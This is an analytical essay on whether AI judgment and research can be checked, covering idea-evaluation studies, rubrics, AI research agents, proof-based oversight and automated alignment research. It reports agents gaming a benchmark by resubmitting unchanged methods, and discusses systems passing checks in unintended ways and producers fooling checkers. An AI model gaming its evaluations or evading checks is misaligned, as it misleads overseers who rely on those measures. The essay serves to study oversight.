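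The finding about experts has probably held up better. Their scores before and after the experiment were only weakly related in most cases, and the AI ideas they rated more exciting on paper tended to get lower excitement scores afterwards. Checking ideas reliably was expensive. Si and colleagues paid $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus for each project, and $50 for each of about four reviews, or roughly $2,900 per idea before computing costs. At $150 an hour, the labour alone would have cost more than $15,000 per idea.

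### Citations as a stand-in for quality

Because testing every idea takes so many resources, researchers have looked for a signal that is easier to obtain. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses citations. It defines scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with long-term impact, and measures a paper's impact by its expected total citations.

They built 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, in which one paper had many more citations than the other. A model read both titles and abstracts, chose one paper, and received a reward of 1 if it was the more cited paper and 0 if not. Training raised their best model's accuracy on 1,000 test pairs from 69.7% to 82.7%. GPT-5.4 scored nearly the same, 81.6%, without this training. As in the study by Wen and colleagues, an answer counted as right only if the model also chose the same paper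 when the order of the two was switched.

Training raised the model's accuracy from 71.7% to 83.1% on papers from 2025, which came out after the period covered by its training examples, so it had learned more than which papers were famous. It also became better at predicting which of two conference submissions reviewers had scored higher. Smaller gains remained when both papers came from the same senior researcher or covered similar topics, so the model was not relying only on well-known names or fashionable subjects.

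Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of this judge to train a second model to propose ideas. This model wrote several follow-up ideas for each paper it read, the judge compared every pair, and each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won. Once it was trained, three other language models chose its ideas over the untrained version's 81.5% of the time. Training with a judge that had never learned from citations already raised the figure to 73.0%, so citations added only 8.5 percentage points. Nobody carried out any of the ideas, although Si and colleagues had found that ideas can look much better before they are tried than after.

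Choosing papers by citations instead of quality gives worse papers on average, even if the model predicts citations perfectly. Suppose a paper's citations depend equally on its quality and on how fashionable it is, and that the two are unrelated. The correlation between citations and quality is then about 0.71. By the formula used above for drug tests, the most cited of 1,000 papers has an expected quality of 0.71 × 3.24, or about 2.3 standard deviations above average. Picking the best paper directly would give 3.24. The most cited paper is also expected to be about 2.3 standard deviations more fashionable than average.

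Training can do more damage than selection, because a model that writes ideas can learn to raise whichever part of the score is easier to raise. If a given amount of training could raise fashionableness by 3 or quality by 1, raising fashionableness would always earn the higher reward. The pharmacist whose bonus covers only cleared faults has a similar incentive. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some important papers receive few citations at first, and a model trained on early counts would learn to avoid papers like these.

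### Scoring with a rubric

To train a model with a rubric, a developer gives each criterion a weight, and a grader, usually another model, marks each one as met or not. If w is the weight of a criterion and g is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 when it does not, the reward in reinforcement learning is

(sum of w × g)/(sum of w).

Falck and colleagues used rubrics for replicating scientific papers, but the method could in principle apply to any work where someone can list what matters.

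Suppose the hospital wants a model to propose which drugs the dose program should cover, and the proposals are graded on a rubric with ten criteria. Nine are criteria such as citing current guidelines and counting the patients affected, and the tenth is whether the choice would prevent serious harm. The first proposal meets the nine but picks drugs that rarely harm anyone. The second picks the right drugs but misses two of the nine.

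| | First proposal | Second proposal |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria have weight 1 | 9/10 = 0.90 | 8/10 = 0.80 |
| Preventing harm has weight 5 | 9/14 = 0.64 | 12/14 = 0.86 |

A rubric's weights determine which proposal wins, and choosing them takes judgment. But the hospital, or a company serving many hospitals, only has to choose them once, and a grader can then apply them to thousands of proposals. Rubrics can therefore greatly reduce the hours spent on judgment without removing the need for it.

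The most important criterion may also be the hardest to grade. A grader can check whether a proposal cites a guideline, but judging whether the proposal would prevent harm takes much of the expertise that the rubric was supposed to replace. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites earlier research in which reviews written by language models overemphasized technical validity and underemphasized novelty compared with expert reviews. A model trained on such reviews would probably learn to write technically sound papers that are of little use.

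### Open questions and fixed measures

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and had the papers' original authors grade the results. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was built for. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and separate funds for experiments.

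The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired rented computers that kept crashing and ran hundreds of experiments. This surprised most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand, who had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the authors gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections, and one author called the choice of experiments bizarre.

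The agents began with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' first ideas, but dropped them too quickly. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried six approaches in its first fourteen hours, gave up on all of them after small tests, and wrote a paper arguing that the detector could not work. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unused.

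A separate copy of the model reviewed the agents' drafts of both papers through about fifteen rounds of revision and never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later raised, but it listed them among minor ones, much as a rubric with equal weights would. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims instead of starting again. The model was apparently better at recognising a weak paper than at deciding what to do about it. However, both papers were weak, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have rejected them too.

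Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and other software and found most of the same failures. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had restricted the model's abilities in AI research.

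Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) got much better results with the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Alignment failures are behaviours that developers don't want, such as deceiving users or flattering them. For each of ten failures, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing ways to retrain a small model and seeing one another's scores. Each attempt took about 30 minutes of computing. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large.

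Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method for one of seven failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents' winner was the best of about 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. In a fairer test of human judgment, 30 runs in which agents started from a researcher's idea did about as well as 30 in which they chose their own direction.

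Before any agent started, people had decided which ten behaviours counted as failures, which benchmarks measured them and how to combine the scores. For each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

(new score − old score)/(best possible score − old score).

The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is the nth root of the product of n shares. Suppose one method achieves shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 on three benchmarks, and another achieves 0.4 on each. The first method has the higher ordinary average, 0.6 to 0.4, but the second has the higher geometric mean, 0.4 to 0. Whoever chose the geometric mean had already decided that gains on other benchmarks cannot make up for no improvement on one.

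Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. For three of the seven failures, no human idea that met this condition scored above zero. Some of those ideas might have ranked higher under a different trade-off between safety and ability. Using several benchmarks also mattered, because agents that worked on only one found methods that did not carry over to others.

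The fixed measure also limited cheating but did not prevent it. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of the 39, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

The two studies differ in more than whether someone had chosen the measure of success. Chen and colleagues' agents could test an idea in half an hour, and they competed with proposals instead of finished papers. Two of the study's three authors are also affiliated with Anthropic, which makes the model. But the contrast fits the view that current agents do well once people have decided what counts as success and can measure it quickly. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn that where people cannot do this, even an AI system that isn't trying to mislead anyone could produce convincing safety research with errors that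 neither people nor other AI systems notice, and developers would then trust a model they should not.

### How quickly the human share could shrink

In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The figure is self-reported and based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. It is also unclear how much of the work resembled Chen and colleagues' fixed benchmarks rather than Kirgis and colleagues' open questions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June, describes rapid progress on reproducing published research, where results can be checked against the originals.

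A more relevant test would compare a model's research decisions with people's. According to the website gentic.news, Anthropic ran such a test and found that its best model chose a better next step in a research session than the human did 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The report is second-hand, Anthropic was testing its own product, and the result depends heavily on who decided which step was better.

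The last human tasks may disappear slowly even if automation has been fast so far. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which machines need data to take over a task. Economic activity produces these data as a by-product, and most are specific to one task, although data from one task can also help with others. Depending on the conditions, the economy ends up either partly or fully automated. Even when it is heading for full automation, the share of tasks left to people eventually follows a power law, so it shrinks much more slowly than if it halved at regular intervals.

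The figures below illustrate the difference between the two kinds of decline, using a share that starts at 100% and falls to 50% in ten years. They do not come from the model.

| Years | Halving every ten years | Power law, 1/(1 + years/10) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 30 | 12.5% | 25% |
| 70 | 0.8% | 12.5% |

Such a slow decline can arise, for example, if data accumulate steadily and half of all tasks need more than one unit of data, a quarter need more than three, and an eighth need more than seven. Machines then take over the easy half quickly, but each further halving of the remaining tasks takes about twice as long as the last. Machines would take over many judgments late, because one-off decisions, such as whether a hospital should adopt a dose program, generate very little data. How long this lack of data protects the people who make such decisions depends on how much a model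 can learn from other hospitals or from other kinds of decisions.

The model is theoretical and does not forecast how many years any of this would take. When Farboodi and colleagues also let capital accumulate in the model, output grows explosively but wages stagnate in the long run.

### Is checking easier than producing?

Much of the hope that people can supervise machines with better judgment than their own depends on the assumption that recognising a good answer is easier than finding one. John Wentworth and Paul Christiano, who both work on keeping AI systems under human control, have debated whether that assumption is true.

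Wentworth argued that people get the idea that checking is easier than producing from a biased set of examples. NP is a class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as sudoku. Most computer scientists believe that some of these solutions are hard to find, but this shows only that checking is easier than producing among problems whose solutions are easy to check. His counterexample is a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops. Anyone can write one, for instance by telling the computer to print a word and stop, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide for every program whether it halts.

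Christiano replied that people believe checking work is easier than doing it because, in everyday experience, it mostly is. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and investigators often catch fraud with a fraction of the effort that went into it. Someone who asks for a program that halts and gets one she can't understand can send it back and ask for a simpler one, instead of working out whether it halts.

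Wentworth answered that this fails when the producer may be trying to fool the checker, because the checker has to be ready for every trick while the producer needs only one that works. Reviewing papers seems easy because nobody expects reviewers to catch every mistake. He said it is easier to write secure software than to verify that somebody else's software is secure.

Christiano accepted the point about software but thought that a second AI system could search for the flaws. Finding a security hole may be very hard, but an expert can usually confirm it quickly once someone points it out. He asked for examples of flaws that people can't recognise even when shown them. Wentworth thought that the lack of examples proved little, since people would mostly fail to notice such flaws. A reader added that confirming individual flaws doesn't show that none are left.

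Whether judgment can be checked depends partly on how easy it is to confirm a valid criticism. If an AI system recommends that the dose program cover ten drugs, and another system points out that the hospital stopped using three of them last year, a pharmacist can confirm this in minutes. If the second system says instead that a different ten would prevent more harm, she may have no way to tell which system is right. Criticisms of research ideas are often hard to confirm too. A critic who says that an idea will fail may be correct, but the experts in Wen and colleagues' study could not reliably tell good ideas from bad ones, and confirming the criticism might take a hundred hours. This seems to be the kind of case that Christiano asked for, although it concerns forecasts instead of software.

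Sending unclear answers back also has a drawback. An AI system that has to make every recommendation easy to accept will tend to propose what people already believe. The hospital would get sensible drug choices but might miss an unusual one that would have saved more patients.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested how much AI help improves human checking. They selected 191 questions on which GPT-5-mini was unsure, and showed people the model's two most likely answers with an explanation of each. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 percentage points when the model's suggestion was right, but the gain when the suggestion was wrong was too small to distinguish from chance. The help mostly led people to accept correct answers, without making them much better at catching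 mistakes.

In another version, the model split each question into parts and passed the ones it was unsure of to a person. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts but did not raise it on questions about whether somebody was being deceptive. Xu and colleagues suggest that the parts covered what a conversation was about, while the deception was visible only in the conversation as a whole. The participants were members of the public who used a fairly weak model and saw no specific criticisms, so Christiano's proposal might still work better.

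Another reply to Wentworth was that the person who wrote the halting program never had to show that it halts. If the buyer demands that every program come with a proof she can follow, checking becomes easy again and the producer has to do the hard work of proving that the program halts. An AI system that recommends ten drugs can also give reasons, but the choice could still be wrong even if the pharmacist can follow every reason.

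## How far proof-based oversight reaches

Under proof-based oversight, an AI system must give the right answer and prove that it is right to a checker that doesn't assume the system is reliable. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to do both. Their approach gives users an unusually strong guarantee, but only for questions that have a mathematically defined answer.

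### Models that prove their answers

A self-proving model first answers a question. A verifier, which is a short program that people wrote and analysed beforehand, may then send the model further queries, and finally accepts or rejects the answer. If the answer is right, some prover must always be able to convince the verifier (completeness). If the answer is wrong, then

chance that the verifier accepts ≤ e

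for every question and every prover (soundness), where e is the soundness error. This limit holds even if the prover has unlimited computing power and has read the verifier's code.

With a sound verifier, a user can check the answer to her own question instead of relying on the model's average accuracy. Soundness does not determine how often the model convinces the verifier. If the model convinces it on a share β of typical questions, then the model answers at least a share β − e of all typical questions correctly, because the verifier accepts wrong answers on at most a share e of them.

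Even if e, the verifier's maximum chance of accepting a wrong answer, is small, many of the answers it accepts can be wrong. Suppose e is one in 1,000, and the questions are so hard that the model answers only one in 1,000 correctly. Out of a million questions, the verifier accepts the 1,000 right answers and could also accept about 1,000 wrong ones. Running the verifier twice with fresh random queries reduces e to one in a million, so only about one in 1,000 accepted answers would be wrong.

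Amit and colleagues tested the idea on the greatest common divisor (GCD), the largest whole number that divides two others exactly. The GCD of 212 and 159 is 53. As proof, the model supplies two whole numbers, here 1 and −1, and the verifier checks that

1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 = 53

and that 53 divides both 212 and 159. Any number that divides both must also divide the left-hand side, so no common divisor can be larger than 53. A model that claimed the answer was 51 would fail because 51 doesn't divide 212. A model that claimed 1 would fail because every sum of this form is a multiple of 53. No wrong answer can pass, so e is zero.

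The model was tiny by current standards, with 6.3 million parameters (adjustable values), and worked with numbers up to 10,000. Amit and colleagues trained it in several ways. In transcript learning, the model imitates proofs that the verifier accepts. A developer can produce these proofs by running a known method, or by choosing a solution first and constructing a problem to fit it. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model writes its own proofs and learns from those the verifier accepts, so it must sometimes succeed before it can improve. In annotated transcript learning, the example proofs also include some intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, a method for finding the greatest common divisor (GCD).

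| Training | Right answer | Right answer with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Annotated transcript learning | 98.6% | 96.0% |

According to the paper's text, verifier feedback improved results from 40% to 79.3%, but one of its graphs starts from 48%. The run with verifier feedback took more than a month on one graphics processor, compared with about 75 minutes for a run with annotations.

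After plain transcript learning, the model got 98.8% of answers right but proved only 60.3%. A user who accepted only proven answers would therefore have thrown away 38.5% of all answers even though they were right. Annotations reduced this share to 2.6%. The annotated models also proved some answers that took more steps of Euclid's algorithm than their training examples had shown, so they had learned to do more than copy those steps.

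In principle, interactive proofs of this kind exist for every yes-or-no question that a computer can settle with a reasonable amount of memory, although finding the proof may take an impractical amount of computing. Somebody also has to write a verifier for each task, and with current methods each task needs its own model. The hospital could use this approach to check that a dose satisfies a formula, but not to check its choice of drugs.

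Later researchers have tried to do without a handwritten verifier. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) studies verifiers that are trained models. These could work on tasks that nobody can specify, but without the limit on e that people can prove for a simple program. Developers have also widely adopted training that rewards a model for passing an automatic check, which Amit and colleagues regard as a version of their verifier feedback. Many such checks have no proven limit on their soundness error. Human verifiers raise a similar problem. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the classical theory assumes a verifier that carries out every check exactly, which a tired pharmacist will not always do.

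### Certifying average performance

Many useful predictions can't come with a proof. For example, nobody can prove today that a particular patient's kidneys will fail next month. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to certify how well a predictor does on average.

Suppose a company sells the hospital a model that predicts kidney damage, and in a small trial the model is correct for 80% of the hospital's own patients. The hospital has a rough idea of the model's accuracy, but it doesn't know whether a better-trained model of the same kind would have reached 90%. *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML* (Shafer, 2026) introduces the problem with a similar example of a buyer and a seller.

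PAC verification (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") compares the model with the best one in a fixed class of possible models. The buyer wants to accept a model only if

its error ≤ the lowest error in the class + ε,

where ε is the shortfall that the buyer is willing to tolerate. Whatever the seller does, the chance that the buyer accepts a model that breaks this condition must be small. An honest seller with a good model must also be able to get it accepted.

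The certificate covers the average error on patients like those in the buyer's data, not the error for any single patient. Even the best model in a poor class can still predict badly. The certificate also assumes that kidney damage is worth predicting and that doctors recorded it correctly.

The buyer benefits most if verifying a model takes less data than training one. Goldwasser and colleagues found one class of models for which verifying takes much less data, and another for which it takes almost as much as learning from scratch. In the second class, an untrusted seller's help saves the buyer little data.

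The buyer can sometimes save effort by hiding questions it already knows the answers to among those it sends the seller. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026) describes a protocol from the original work in which the seller labels a set of inputs without knowing which ones the buyer can check. In a simplified version, if 5% of the seller's labels were false, 60 hidden checks would expose at least one false label about 95% of the time.

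A seller might not want to go through this with every customer, so Ngo and Kim designed certificates that a seller publishes once and each hospital checks against its own patients. If training makes k queries to the data, each of which may depend on earlier results, the number of patient records needed grows roughly with √k for training but only with the logarithm of k for checking. For a million queries, √k is 1,000 and the natural logarithm is about 14. The checker still has to retrace the whole computation, so the certificate reduces the data needed but not the computing time. Ngo and Kim also prove that, for a large group of such protocols, the number of queries the checker needs grows extremely fast as the class of models becomes richer.

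The hospital may only want to confirm a simple average, such as the share of a model's recommendations that are harmless. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, show how a buyer can do this while leaving most of the grading to the seller. Estimating the share to within a margin g requires about 1/g² graded recommendations, or 10,000 for a margin of one percentage point. The seller grades them all, and the buyer regrades a random few. To shift the average by g, the seller would have to falsify at least a share g of the grades. If 1% of the grades were false, 300 random checks would miss all of them only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The hospital still has to collect 10,000 random cases, but its pharmacist grades only 300 of them.

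This could make judgment much cheaper to check, as long as the buyer and the seller judge alike. If their grades differ by κ on average, the margin available for catching a dishonest seller shrinks from g to

g − 2κ.

If graders differ by 1% on average, a 5% margin shrinks to 3%. If they differ by 3%, the protocol no longer guarantees anything. The graders' agreement therefore limits how precise a certificate of this kind can be. The Swiss hospitals would have had to settle their differences over gentamicin before they could certify one another's dosing software.

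### Meeting the specification but not the intent

An unwanted output can get past a proof checker in two ways. It can break the specification and be wrongly accepted, or it can meet the specification without being what people wanted. Let e be the soundness error, and d the chance that an output meets the specification but not the intent. Then

chance of accepting an unwanted output ≤ e + d.

With e at one in a million and d at 5%, the bound is about 5%. Making the checker a thousand times as reliable would hardly change it, while halving d would cut it to about 2.5%. The bound is a share of all outputs, including those the checker rejects, so if the checker accepts only half, up to about 10% of the accepted outputs could be unwanted.

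The soundness error limits what any prover can do, but d depends on the system that produces the outputs. A network that learned from good doctors and also keeps vancomycin under the ceiling would rarely give too little, so d might be small. A network rewarded only for staying under the ceiling could learn to give almost none of the drug, and d would then be close to 1, even though the specification was the same and the proof equally valid. A low d measured on one system is therefore a poor guide to d on another, especially if training has pushed the other system to pass the check in the easiest way.

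People can estimate how many of the outputs that pass are unwanted by judging a random sample of them. If none of 300 is unwanted, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% are. To show in the same way that fewer than one in a million are unwanted, they would have to judge about three million. Proof can make e that small without such effort, but nobody has a comparable method for d.

Part of d comes from translating a plain-language requirement into a formal one. Language models now do some of this translation, and two 2026 benchmarks tested them on TLA+, a language for specifying how a system such as a database may behave over time. In *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026), 25 models with openly available weights each attempted 26 specifications, using four prompt styles. With the most successful style, 8.6% of the 650 attempts passed a model checker, a program that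 explores the states a specified system can reach. The other styles all scored 0%, but the paper attributes this to errors such as missing modules and conflicting directories, so those scores are weak evidence of how well the models understood the requirements.

*TLA+-Bench* (2026) found that the strongest model it tested wrote a correct specification 16% of the time, or 26% when given the names that the checker expected. Open models scored at most 1%. All the models wrote valid TLA+ far more often than correct TLA+, so a specification can pass an automated validity check and still describe the wrong system. The scores also depend heavily on how strict the grading is, with different grading choices giving success rates of 10.0% and 1.7% on the same set of outputs.

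The dangerous specifications are the wrong ones that pass the checks. One that fails does no harm if somebody then corrects it, so these failure rates are not estimates of d. *TLA+-Bench* counts a specification as correct if it has the listed properties, so even a correct one may lack a property that nobody thought to list.

In *claimcheck*, Amster and Baker (2026) look for mistranslations by translating the formal statement back into plain English. One model translates it without seeing the original requirement, so it can't simply repeat the requirement, and another judges whether the two texts mean the same thing. Amster and Baker also collected 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal statements, in four formal languages, to measure how often the two match.

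Translating back can't reveal a requirement that the author forgot. The vancomycin ceiling would translate accurately in both directions, but the translation wouldn't show that a rule against giving too little was missing.

### When the uncertified steps set the limit

Suppose that a job has ten steps, each of which succeeds 90% of the time, and that every step must succeed, as in O-ring production. If failures are independent, the whole job succeeds with probability

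0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

If proofs raise eight of the steps to 99.9%, the figure becomes

0.999⁸ × 0.9² ≈ 0.80.

If a task succeeds only when all ten of its steps do, and two of those steps each succeed 90% of the time independently, perfect proofs for the other eight could not raise the task's chance of success above 0.9², or 81%, until those two improve. This limit does not apply if each step contributes a tenth of the value whether or not the others succeed.

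| | Every step must succeed: chance of success | Steps add up: average share of value |
|---|---|---|
| No step certified | 35% | 90% |
| Eight steps certified to 99.9% | 80% | 98% |
| The other two also raised to 95% | 90% | 99% |

Suppose a task has ten steps, each done correctly 90% of the time, and succeeds only if every step does. Raising two of the steps to 95% increases the chance of success by about 4 percentage points. If the other eight are certified by proof and only these two are left to judgment, the same improvement adds about 9 points. Proof and judgment are complements in this case, because certifying some steps makes it more valuable to improve the rest. If each step instead contributes a tenth of the task's value on its own, the improvement adds one point whether or not the other eight are certified.

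The dose program is partly a chain and partly a set of separate tasks. Its specification and code form a chain, because a wrong dose ceiling can ruin every correct calculation that follows. But the program can handle vancomycin well even if its gentamicin doses are bad, unless a patient takes both drugs. A hospital that certified the calculations for 20 drugs would benefit from each one whose limits were right.

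The 81% ceiling also depends on the two uncertified steps failing independently. If they always failed together, perhaps because one misunderstanding spoiled both, the ceiling would be 90%. The 99.9% figure for a certified step also has to include d, because even a flawless proof would not get a step to 99.9% if its specification missed what people wanted 5% of the time.

### Excluding harm without proving merit

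If the argument so far is right, proof-based oversight would leave much of the value of work uncertified. It might still rule out a larger share of the danger, because people can sometimes prove that a piece of work will not cause a particular harm even when nobody can prove that the work is good.

Suppose an AI system recommends which drugs the dose program should cover and also has access to the hospital's records. Each year there is a 1% chance that it will alter doses throughout the hospital, at a cost of $10 million, and a 20% chance that it will recommend the wrong drugs, at a cost of $100,000. With these invented figures, the expected annual losses are $100,000 and $20,000. A proof that the system can't write to the records would remove five sixths of the total expected loss, although the hospital would know no more about the quality of the recommendations.

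The best-known real example is seL4, a kernel, the central part of an operating system that controls what other programs can do. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported a machine-checked proof that the kernel's C code follows its specification. Researchers later proved that a correctly configured seL4 kernel can stop programs from interfering with one another's data. This protection doesn't depend on whether a program is useful, well written or malicious. A hospital could run an AI system's untested code in one compartment and its infusion pump controls in another, and the proof would cover the separation between them.

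This protection took a lot of work. Klein and colleagues needed about 20 person-years for roughly 8,700 lines of C, or about 435 lines per person-year, although part of that time went on tools that others could reuse. The proof also assumes that the hardware works as described. The processor flaws Meltdown and Spectre, disclosed in 2018, let programs read protected memory by exploiting the hardware itself, which a proof about the kernel's code does not rule out.

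Even so, such proofs have stood up to attack. The US defence research agency DARPA used seL4 in a programme called HACMS. Attackers who already controlled part of an unmanned helicopter's computer could not reach the systems that flew it. ARIA (2025), Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cites HACMS to show that verified software can be meaningfully secure. ARIA's chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, led HACMS, so the agency isn't a neutral judge, but the example still shows that proofs can protect more than toy programs.

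Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want to extend this kind of assurance from software to the physical world. Their proposal needs a world model, which describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the system stays within them. The proof is then only as good as the world model. If m is the chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters, the earlier bound becomes

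chance of accepting an unwanted output ≤ e + m + d.

For the vancomycin network, m includes the chance that its simplified model of the body gives the wrong concentration.

In *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that m will often be too large for strong guarantees. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules that a proof could start from, and even with such rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough. He adds that engineers have known about these limits for decades. The proof for GlucOS had a modest version of this problem because it relied on a biological state that the software could not observe.

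Steve Omohundro, a supporter of provably safe AI, agreed in the comments on *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* with most of its specific points but not its conclusion. He accepted that the limited use of formal methods so far is some evidence that they are difficult. But he expects AI systems to become much better at mathematics and attackers to become much more powerful, which would make proofs easier to produce and more necessary. This is a good answer to the objection that proofs take too much work. It is a less convincing answer to the objection that rules and measurements are missing, because an AI system that is better at mathematics still can't deduce the state of a patient's kidneys from a poor blood test.

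*Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a toy example in which an automated system extracted a program from a neural network that had learned to add, then proved that the program adds all numbers correctly. The speaker proposes banning artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, much as the law bans the sale of drugs that lack them. But addition has an exact definition. The safety bounds for drugs come from trials on patients, so the drug comparison supports careful measurement at least as much as proof.

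The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* argues that some proposals for proving biological safety would require roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He broadly supports using AI to build verified software, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety, partly because people who gave up generally capable AI for verified tools would be at a competitive disadvantage.

Later developments fit the narrower view of proof fairly well. ARIA funded the Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple led at first. Ammann, its later director, writes in her programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that the programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could bring economic benefits in business-critical and safety-critical fields. In late 2025 ARIA moved the programme away from its planned machine-learning work and toward tools for formal verification, mainly to protect critical infrastructure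 such as power grids and air traffic control from cyberattack. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the next efforts will probably concentrate on cybersecurity and microelectronics.

People designed software and microchips, so they can describe how these work much better than they can describe how a living body does. Proofs have a better chance there for the reasons Dickson gives. ARIA gave different reasons for changing course. It expected AI to transform society sooner, so it wanted results sooner, and feedback is faster in information technology. The programme continues, and in September 2026 ARIA invited proposals for a small number of new projects.

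Proof seems most useful where harm can only occur through something people can describe exactly, such as a file, a network connection or the controls of a pump. It offers much less protection where the harm comes from people acting on bad advice. For example, a verified kernel can stop an AI system from changing a dose directly, but it can't stop the system from persuading a doctor to change it.

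### Alignment research as a test case

Alignment research, which tries to ensure that AI systems do what people intend, combines these difficulties. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) asks whether AI systems could safely do most of this research, which he divides by how people can evaluate it. He is most optimistic about work that people can check through experiments, formal methods or both, and he calls the rest conceptual. The examples below are not his.

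| Research task | Main way to check it |
|---|---|
| Build a compartment that an AI agent's code can't escape | Formal proof, given working hardware |
| Train a model to flatter users less often | Experiment with an agreed measure |
| Decide whether the measure would still mean anything for a much more capable model | Argument and judgment |

Proof covers only part of the work that Carlsmith expects people to be able to evaluate. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, he says he is especially interested in experiments. The automated researchers that reduced ten known alignment failures worked by experiment, using benchmark scores and no proofs.

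Carlsmith proposes automating much of the work that can be evaluated, then using its results to help automate the rest safely, including conceptual research. For example, experiments might produce AI systems that are more honest about the weaknesses of their own arguments, and people could then rely on those systems more when judging questions that no experiment can settle. He thinks this has a real chance of success but could plausibly fail. In a comment on *Can we safely automate alignment research*, he grants that research to make AI more capable may be inherently easier to automate than alignment research. If so, the systems that need aligning could improve faster than the methods for aligning them.

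A reader objected that Carlsmith underestimates how much ordinary science depends on conceptual progress. If the reader is right, the division is less clean than it looks, because an experiment on a system's honesty tests the right thing only if somebody has worked out what honesty would mean for that system. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* adds that researchers can't safely put a very capable AI system in a position to cause serious harm to see whether it does, so they have to study substitutes such as honesty in safer settings. A proof or an experiment can show that a system does well on the substitute. The chance that it does well there and still behaves badly when the stakes are high is a form of d.

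How much this matters depends on how people use the research. A method that makes models flatter users less is useful even if other projects fail, so the benefits of such methods accumulate. An overall assessment that a system is safe to deploy is more like the ten-step job, because one bad argument about what to measure can invalidate it no matter how many of the other steps people have verified. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* says that hard-to-supervise tasks include judging which research directions are worth pursuing and whether they cover enough of the problem. Those judgments would be among the uncertified steps.

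Proof could still make the research itself safer. A laboratory could run its automated researchers in verified compartments, where they could not tamper with other systems even if their ideas were bad or their intentions hostile. But the most important product of that research is a recommendation to deploy a new system or hold it back. The recommendation has to leave the compartment to be useful, and if it is wrong and people follow it, the compartment will not prevent the harm.
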